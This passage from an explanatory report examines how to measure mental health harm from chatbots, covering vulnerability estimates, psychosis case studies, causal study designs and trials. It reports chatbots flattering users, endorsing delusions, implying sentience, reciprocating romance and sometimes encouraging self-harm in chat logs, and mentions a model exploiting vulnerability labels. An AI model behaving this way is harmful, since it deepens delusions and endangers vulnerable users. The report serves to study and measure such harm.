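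The shape of the tree also limits what the scan can find. A tree that divides by age first has no single branch for long night-time conversations across all ages. The company can add such groups and run the same simulation over the longer list, but this makes the threshold stricter. If nobody recorded what makes people vulnerable, such as a recent bereavement, no combination of age, time of day and conversation length will isolate it.

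### Shrinking small-group estimates

The highest LLR usually reflects chance as well as a real problem, so that group's ratio of 12 / 3 = 4 is probably too high. Shrinkage can correct this, as it does for small numbers of reports. The information component adds one half to the observed and expected counts. Adding 4 to each instead pulls the ratio more strongly towards 1, which suits true ratios that typically vary by about 0.5 around 1. The group's ratio then falls from 4 to (12 + 4) / (3 + 4) = 2.3, while the ratio for all under-18s falls only from 1.5 to 1.4.

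Empirical Bayes methods use data from all the groups to estimate how strongly to shrink each group's estimate. If the groups differ by little more than chance would produce, the shrinkage is heavy. Tan and colleagues favour methods that also give a range for each estimate. They contrast two ratios of 1.5, one with a range of 1.05 to 4.95 and the other with a range of 1.45 to 1.65. Reporting only "1.5" or "signal" would hide this difference in precision.

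Shrinkage discounts extreme rates in small groups as probable flukes, but those are the groups the company is looking for. The best remedy is to collect new data the following month and test only long night-time conversations with under-18s. Because this tests a single group chosen in advance, it needs no correction for searching across many groups. If the company again expects three harmful conversations, finding seven or more would confirm the signal at the 5% level.

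### Vulnerability in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues graded users' vulnerability based on what they revealed in the conversation. About 1 in 300 Claude conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis or immediate danger. That is more than four times the share of conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. Many of these vulnerable users described several troubles at once, such as abuse, debt and suicidal thoughts.

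The team graded three other circumstances on the same scale: emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and the authority users gave it. A user graded mild for authority might tell Claude "you're the expert on this", while one graded severe might submit to its judgment completely. As each of the four circumstances became more severe, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion generally rose. Among those conversations, signs of actual distortion also became more common, and were most strongly linked to authority and attachment. A user's attitude toward the chatbot may therefore be as useful a warning sign as their distress.

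Part of this gradient may come from the grading. The same model judged the user's vulnerability and Claude's potential for harm from the same text, so a despairing tone could have raised both grades. Some definitions also overlap, so a user who asks Claude what to do at every turn will score highly for both dependence and handing over decisions. The gradient is also not a test for interaction, because the team did not compare how two versions of Claude affected the same kinds of users.

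Differences between topics were large:

| Topic | Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Society and culture | about 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Software development | under 1% |

Software accounted for roughly 40% of conversations, so it lowers any overall average. A company can easily break results down by topic, which reveals much less about a user than a diagnosis does. Among the conversations that users rated, the rise over time also appeared within the six riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics cannot explain all of it. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

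### Adolescents

Many young people ask chatbots for emotional advice without telling anyone. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Among those who had asked, 63.3% had told nobody and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult, so parents and doctors are poorly placed to report harm to this group. Almost 92% of those who had asked called the advice at least somewhat helpful, which may reflect good advice or flattery.

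Chatbots may respond worse to adolescents than to adults in the same danger. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found that chatbots respond much less well when users reveal suicidal thoughts indirectly, ambiguously or gradually, as adolescents tend to. But they conclude that chatbots' effect on young people's actual suicide risk is unknown, and most of the studies they reviewed used single messages written by researchers.

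*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* notes that severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents in Chung and colleagues' 36 cases from press reports. Journalists may be especially likely to cover the death of a child, so this is weak evidence that adolescents have a higher rate of severe outcomes.

Distress may also come before heavy use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This suggests that the heaviest adolescent users include many who were already struggling, though one study of common symptoms cannot rule out severe harm to a few.

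### People with psychotic or bipolar disorders

Clinical records provide diagnoses that conversations lack. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They identified 73 patients who had a psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI, then sorted them by hand.

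| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use had worsened the psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) | 27.5 |
| Harmless chatbot use, such as finding recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) | 29 |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) | 36.5 |

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, seven had schizophrenia and eight had an unspecified psychosis. The raters judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and triggered new ones in only three, who had previously been healthy. Most of the 28 had received psychiatric care before, even though many were in their first psychotic episode. Sixteen had been in a psychiatric hospital, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication.

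Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable. Their data fit this suggestion, but the groups are small, and doctors may ask more about chatbots when a patient's psychosis is new and unexplained. The study also lacks the most useful denominator, the number of first-episode patients who used chatbots without getting worse. Its overall figure is 28 of 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%. Bergson and colleagues say this converges with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania, but the similarity means little because those estimates are shares of weekly users and of messages.

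The Danish study of psychiatric notes found that delusions were the most common problem, appearing in 11 of its 38 cases. Mania or a related state appeared in fewer than five, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from giving the exact number. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and he calls the known cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks part of the rise in cases came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

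Surveys can reach people who have never been to a clinic. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed about 950 Americans aged 18 to 25. On a screening questionnaire, 28% scored at elevated risk of psychosis, which is not a diagnosis. This group was no more likely than the rest to have tried a chatbot, but 22% of its chatbot users used one several times a day, compared with 10% of other users. Depending on the question, between 13% and 31% of the elevated-risk group reported chatbot experiences related to delusions, such as using a chatbot to reinforce paranoid or grandiose beliefs.

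Research on the most severe harms is still limited. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, of which 36 dealt mainly with dependence and only seven with psychosis.

### Guessing who is vulnerable

A company could look for vulnerable users by having a model guess each user's age or state of mind from private conversations. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and the model correctly labels 80% of them but also wrongly labels 5% of everyone else. It would then label 6.5% of all users as vulnerable, and about three-quarters of those labels would be wrong.

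Labels that poor are still useful for measurement. In the opening example, the rate of harm among labelled users would rise from 0.1% to 0.32%. The company could detect this with about 103,000 users on each version, a fifth as many as it would need without labels. It could delete the labels after calculating the rates.

The same errors do much more damage if the company acts on individual users. An adult misclassified as a child may lose access to parts of the service, and a novelist who writes about voices may get crisis messages instead of help with a chapter. A man who already believes that strangers are watching him would take it as proof if he learned that a company had secretly classified him as paranoid. Correct labels carry risks too, because people could lose jobs or relationships if someone stole a list of users with suspected psychosis. A chatbot that could see the labels might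 also learn to exploit them, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

If a company refuses to guess which users are vulnerable, harm to those users stays hidden in the average. The case for guessing is strongest when the company uses its guesses only to compare rates of harm, keeps them away from the chatbot and its training, and deletes them quickly. Outsiders would have to check that it did so, since the guesses would also be useful for advertising or for keeping people in the app.

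### Alternatives to guessing

In **voluntary panels**, people agree to share their conversations and state their own age and diagnoses, but even a large panel may include no one who comes to severe harm. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 3,363 young people typed into AI apps, a large panel by research standards. If 2% of a panel that size were vulnerable and 1% of those people came to severe harm, the researchers could expect 0.7 cases.

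Panels can still show what different groups do. Tool use, such as homework help, was the most common activity in this panel, but violence and sexual or romantic role-play were relatively more common among the younger users. The data came from a monitoring app that parents pay for and install, so they leave out children whose parents don't supervise them this way. They also leave out the chatbot's replies and anything that happened to the child afterwards. The ages are doubtful too, since the records list eight users as one year old.

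With users' consent, researchers could link conversations to medical records, which would show both the diagnosis and the outcome. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients and include their chat logs. But many people at risk have no relevant record. McBain and colleagues' figures imply that about 70% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had not discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months. Someone having a paranoid episode is also unlikely to consent, and may not be able to give meaningful consent. Researchers could ask people before they become ill or after they recover, though asking only after recovery would miss those who never recover.

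**Asking users.** The chatbot service in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* used a questionnaire to screen its users for suicidal thoughts. Positive answers were more common than in ordinary outpatient care, and more common among younger and less educated users. Most users who screened positive said they were already receiving psychiatric care. The service provided mental health support to people with jobs and insurance, but users of a general chatbot might resent such questions or answer them falsely.

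A company can group users by behaviour without deciding whether anyone is ill, for example by comparing people who chat for hours at night with people who don't. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* supports this approach, since it lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the changes that may precede a crisis.

Behaviour is only a rough guide to vulnerability. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 47% of those who used chatbots several times a day were at elevated risk of psychosis, compared with 28% of the whole sample. But the other 53% of these heavy users were at low risk, and 78% of the chatbot users at elevated risk used chatbots less often. The time of day is also ambiguous, because someone using a chatbot at night may be working a night shift or having a manic episode.

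The chatbot can also change how people use it. If a new version keeps people talking longer, the "long conversations" group will include different people than before, so comparing it across versions will be misleading. The scan of age, time and length has this weakness. The company can avoid it by grouping users by their behaviour in the month before they got the new version, but it will then have no group for people who started using the chatbot the week the new version reached them.

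## Whether the chatbot caused the harm

People in crisis turn to chatbots, so some users will become psychotic or die by suicide even if the chatbot has no effect on them or helps a little. To show that a chatbot caused harm, investigators have to estimate what would have happened without it.

### Deaths expected with no effect

KFF's *Suicide Deaths*, an analysis of official US data, puts the 2024 suicide rate at 13.7 per 100,000 people after adjusting for age. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, give a provisional total of 48,789 suicides for 2025, almost the same as the 48,824 in 2024, so the rate is still a reasonable guide. For 100 million American chatbot users over a year, it gives

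100,000,000 × 13.7 / 100,000 = 13,700 deaths

That is about 260 deaths a week. If one in ten of these people had told a chatbot about their despair, about 1,370 families a year could find a transcript about suicide on a dead relative's phone, even if chatbots had made no difference to anyone.

Suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicides. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* estimates that 14.3 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2024, 4.6 million (about 1.7% of adults) planned an attempt, and 2.2 million made one. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent is therefore not, on its own, evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal.

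Observed-versus-expected analysis compares the observed number of cases with the number expected from a background figure like this one. Suppose 2 million people use a companion app for a year. At the national rate, 274 of them would die by suicide. If 330 do, the ratio is 330 / 274 = 1.20, with a 95% interval of about 1.07 to 1.34, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But lonely and depressed people may be more likely to choose such an app. If its users had a suicide rate 20% above the national one before they started using it, the expected number would be 329 and the excess would disappear. This is confounding, a misleading association that arises because the people exposed already differed from the rest.

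A small effect on a large service is even harder to find. If a chatbot caused 100 extra suicides among 100 million users, the total would rise by 0.7%, but chance alone could move it by about 230 either way. The mix of users could move it further, because American men die by suicide at nearly four times the rate of women. If 55% of users were men instead of 50%, the expected total would rise by about 800.

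National trends show no sign of a large increase in suicides or suicide attempts. In *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues found that such visits fell as a share of all US emergency visits between 2021 and 2025, with the largest falls among adolescents. KFF suggests that a new crisis line and distance from the pandemic may have contributed to the small decline in suicides since 2022. A few hundred deaths caused or prevented by chatbots would not be visible in these totals.

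This kind of analysis works best when the harm hardly ever occurs without the product, as with the limb deformities that thalidomide caused. Suicide and psychosis were common long before chatbots, so investigators also need other methods.

### Assessing one case

Doctors who suspect that a drug has injured a patient ask a standard set of questions. The Naranjo scale, a checklist from 1981, gives points for the answers to ten of them. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Five of the questions adapt fairly easily to chatbots:

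| Question about a drug | Points | Version for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm begin after the patient took it? | +2 if yes, −1 if no | Do dated messages show heavy use before the first symptoms? |
| Did the harm ease when the patient stopped? | +1 if yes | Did symptoms ease when the person stopped, or when the company withdrew that version? |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 if yes, −1 if no | Did symptoms return with renewed use, while nothing else changed? |
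| Could something else have caused it? | −1 if yes, +2 if no | Was there drug use, lost sleep, infection, bereavement or earlier illness? |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 if yes | Did symptoms follow the hours of use, or the number of replies that endorsed the belief? |

Drug specialists call the second test dechallenge and the third rechallenge. Both are hard to interpret in the published chatbot cases. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who developed delusions during intensive chatbot use, and whose chat logs show the chatbot encouraging them. Her delusions resolved after she went into hospital and took antipsychotic medication. They returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily. The medication could explain her recovery, and her relapse has at least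 three possible causes. Her case would score about 2 on the Naranjo scale, which makes the chatbot a "possible" cause. It would get two points for timing and one for objective evidence of the illness, and lose one for the other possible causes.

These cases often have other possible causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. For three months, she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. The timing is consistent with the chatbot having contributed, but she had also had a cold and total insomnia for a week, and infection and sleep loss can contribute to such symptoms. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of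 several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

Sometimes the illness clearly began before the chatbot use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Six weeks of treatment had helped only a little, and he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot can't have started his psychosis, but may have kept it going. His growing use may also have been a symptom of an illness that was not responding to treatment.

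A model rollback is a withdrawal test on a much larger scale. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it ended the exposure for hundreds of millions of people within about a day, whether or not they wanted to stop. OpenAI could have identified users whose messages showed delusions before the rollback and checked whether the delusions faded afterward. Because people selected at their worst tend to improve anyway, it would have needed a comparison, such as how much users selected the same way a month earlier improved without a rollback.

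If a user does not improve after a company replaces the chatbot version, the original version could still have caused the delusion, because the replacement may also be sycophantic and a delusion can outlast its cause. The company also could not ethically bring back a version it suspects of causing delusions to see whether they return.

Unlike investigators of a drug case, investigators of a chatbot case have a transcript. They can use it to check whether the user or the chatbot first suggested that the neighbours were spies. They can also send the user's messages to another model to see whether it answers more safely, but this doesn't show whether the user would have believed those answers.

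### Comparing many users

Three designs can provide stronger evidence than single cases. They need different data and leave different problems unsolved.

| Design | Data needed | Bias it removes | Bias or difficulty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised staged release | Each user's assigned version, and outcomes for everyone, including those who leave | Differences between the groups of users, whether or not anyone measured them | Few severe events; use of other chatbots; no group without a chatbot |
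| Before and after an update | The exact date of the update and of each outcome | Differences between people that stay the same | News coverage, seasons, new users and other changes at the same time |
| Self-controlled case series | Dates of use and of the harm, for harmed people only | Everything about a person that stays the same | Illness that changes both use and risk; harm that changes later use |

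In a randomised staged release, the company chooses by lottery who gets the new version first. It must analyse people in their original group even if they stop using the chatbot, since those who leave may be the ones it harmed. The main difficulty is the number of users needed. At the US suicide rate, about 1.1 people in 100,000 die by suicide in a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate over one month, the company would need about 2.1 million users in each group, or about 144 million to detect a 10% increase. Psychiatric admissions are more common than suicides, so detecting a change in them would take fewer users. To count suicides, the company would also have to link accounts to death records, which requires consent or a trusted intermediary.

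A before-and-after comparison does not require random assignment, but it is easy to misread. Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients at Vanderbilt whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 24 of them in notes written after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Allowing for the length of each period, cases were about four and a half times as frequent after the release as before. Bergson and colleagues point to GPT-4o's sycophancy but say their design cannot establish cause. ChatGPT's audience also grew severalfold, and psychiatrists had begun to hear about such cases, either of which could have contributed to the increase.

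A comparison group reduces this problem. Suppose crises rise by 30% among one chatbot's users after an update, and by 20% over the same weeks among users of a chatbot that did not change. If the two groups would have followed the same trend without the update, then the update increased crises by about 8% (1.30 / 1.20 ≈ 1.08).

The self-controlled case series, which vaccine researchers often use, compares each person with themselves at other times. Suppose 100 people each had one psychiatric admission during a year in which they used a chatbot heavily for 60 days. If heavy use made no difference, about 16 of the admissions would fall within those 60-day periods. If 33 do, the rate ratio is

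(33 / 60) / (67 / 305) = 2.5

Admission was two and a half times as likely on a day of heavy use as on another day. Childhood, genes and long-standing diagnoses cannot explain this, because they are the same on both kinds of day. But a developing manic episode could, since it can make a person sleep less, chat all night and need to be hospitalized. Analysts can check whether emergency visits rose in the two weeks before heavy use began. If they did, the illness probably came first.

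The standard method also assumes that the harm does not affect later exposure. Death ends all exposure, so the method needs to be modified for suicides. It also needs care when used for admissions, because a ward may take a patient's phone away.

Combining two of the designs would solve part of the problem. If analysts count exposure from the day the company moved a user to the new version, the user's mood cannot determine the date. But the company has to move users on different days, because if everyone switches at once, analysts cannot separate the new version's effect from that of, say, a frightening news story in the same week.

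### Chat logs from people who reported harm

None of the published evidence on severe harm comes from these designs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It examines logs from 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, 81% of them with GPT-4o. One of the users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

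The team read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, such as "endorses delusion", "claims unique connection" and "discourages self-harm". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, applied the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context. It agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time on a sample of 560 messages. Two researchers also read every message the model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and rejected 12 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 51 of the 133 for violent ones.

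More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it implied that it was sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest itself within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

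The chatbots' answers to people in danger were inconsistent. In the 69 cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm about 10% of the time. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts.

These logs are good evidence of what chatbots wrote to people who were becoming seriously unwell, but much weaker evidence that the chatbots caused the harm. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, and the team excluded logs without signs of delusion. If people who chatted for just as many hours and stayed well received just as much flattery, the 70% figure would do little to explain why others became unwell. Moore and colleagues say that their codes also describe behaviour in harmless conversations.

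The same limit applies to their finding on engagement. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study that UCSF researchers plan to run with Stanford, comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could show whether symptoms or heavy use came first.

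### How agreement could strengthen a delusion

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose a feedback loop that would explain such conversations. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The loop has four steps:

1. A user voices a suspicion.
2. The chatbot agrees, partly because preference training rewarded agreement.
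3. The user takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more certain.
4. The user states the belief more strongly, and this becomes part of the conversation that shapes the chatbot's next reply.

A small calculation shows why the third step matters. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that his colleagues are plotting against him. He assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if the plot is real, so he should double the odds each time it agrees. After four agreements, the odds are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the plot was real, its agreement is no evidence, and he should still think the chance is 20%.

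Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. If the man quadrupled the odds with each agreement, he would reach 80% after only two. They also think isolation adds to the risk, because an isolated user has fewer people to test a belief against.

They tested the loop in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia who was worried about an event at work, and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. But the team had instructed the chatbot to respond in one of six styles, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive, and no human took part. The simulation shows that two language models can amplify each other's paranoia, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot does this to a person.

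### Trials of prolonged use

Randomised trials have tested milder effects on real people. The largest, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it only once. To vary the dose of warmth, the team adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, which ranged in manner from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship.

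The warmer versions made people more attached. Sadness at the end of a conversation was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the colder versions. Attachment was greatest with moderately warm versions, not the warmest ones. People rated warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth, so early ratings overstated how much people would like them later. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

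The month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT is easier to misinterpret. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer use. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so it might have fallen anyway.

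In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika or, as a control group, play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no significant difference in social health between the groups. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but this finding is a correlation because the study did not randomly assign how humanlike they found it.

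These trials are too small to detect rare, severe harm. Even if none of the 2,028 daily users in Kirk and colleagues' trial had come to severe harm, the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 676. A trial designed to cause such harm would be unethical, and Diel and colleagues' review found no randomised trials focused on harm. A staged release partly avoids the ethical problem, because the company intends to release the new version anyway and a lottery only decides who gets it first. The company would still have to stop the release if the new version looked more dangerous.

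Longer studies have had to observe how people choose to use chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Using the chatbot for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently through less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who did not return, but the correction depends on assumptions about why they left. Something that happened during the year, such as a divorce, could also have increased companion use and lowered well-being.

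### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Many clinicians and researchers think the term "AI psychosis" is too strong. *Digital Adverse Events* says that "AI-induced psychosis" implies more causality than the evidence supports. It proposes "digital adverse events", which, like the drug regulators' term, does not assume a cause. UCSF's researchers prefer "AI-associated psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, says that the case reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

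Sceptics also argue that chatbots may shape what a delusion is about without causing any additional illness. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* treats the recent cases as a continuation of older delusions about the media. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 description of patients who believed an "influencing machine" controlled them through invisible wires. Bergson and colleagues' data give this argument some support, since as many patients had delusions about AI without any recorded chatbot use as got worse while using a chatbot.

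But a chatbot, unlike a newsreader on television, answers the person who has a delusion. It can supply new arguments for his belief and praise him for having seen the truth. So even if chatbots cause no new cases of psychosis, they could strengthen or prolong existing delusions, or make people more likely to act on them. Bergson and colleagues' raters mostly saw this kind of amplification, but they judged from clinical notes and had no comparison to show how the patients would have fared without the chatbot. Østergaard, who led the Danish study, likewise says in Healthcare in Europe that "it is difficult to prove a causal link".

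The evidence that chatbots worsen existing mental illness is stronger than the evidence that they make previously healthy people psychotic. The evidence for worsening includes transcripts of chatbots endorsing delusions, clinicians' judgments and a plausible mechanism. Only a few cases, which have other possible causes, support the claim about previously healthy people. No one knows how often either happens.

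### Benefits and the net effect

Chatbots also help people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial, people who used the well-being app Flourish reported 0.33 standard deviations more positive emotion than the control group by the end. Moore and colleagues cite a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot in which symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell significantly more among users than among people on a waiting list. Researchers designed both products for mental health, so the results may not apply to a general chatbot or a companion app.

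Most of the people interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their romantic relationship with an AI had been good for them. One woman said her AI companion's support had helped her keep taking her medication. Another participant did not know whether the chatbot's answer had been right "or just the answer I wanted to hear", but felt it had helped. Such accounts are hard to interpret, because a user with a delusion they welcomed might describe a chatbot in much the same way.

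Benefits can hide harm in an observed-versus-expected analysis, just as satisfied users can hide it in an average rating. Suppose a chatbot prevents 300 suicides a year among 100 million Americans but causes 100 others. The yearly total would fall from 13,700 to 13,500, a change small enough to be due to chance, and the total would not show the 100 deaths the chatbot caused. Banning the chatbot would prevent those deaths, but the 300 suicides it had been preventing would then occur.

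The company does not have to choose between those outcomes if it can build a version that keeps the benefit and causes fewer deaths. A randomised comparison of two versions can test whether one does this, without first establishing whether chatbots do more good than harm.
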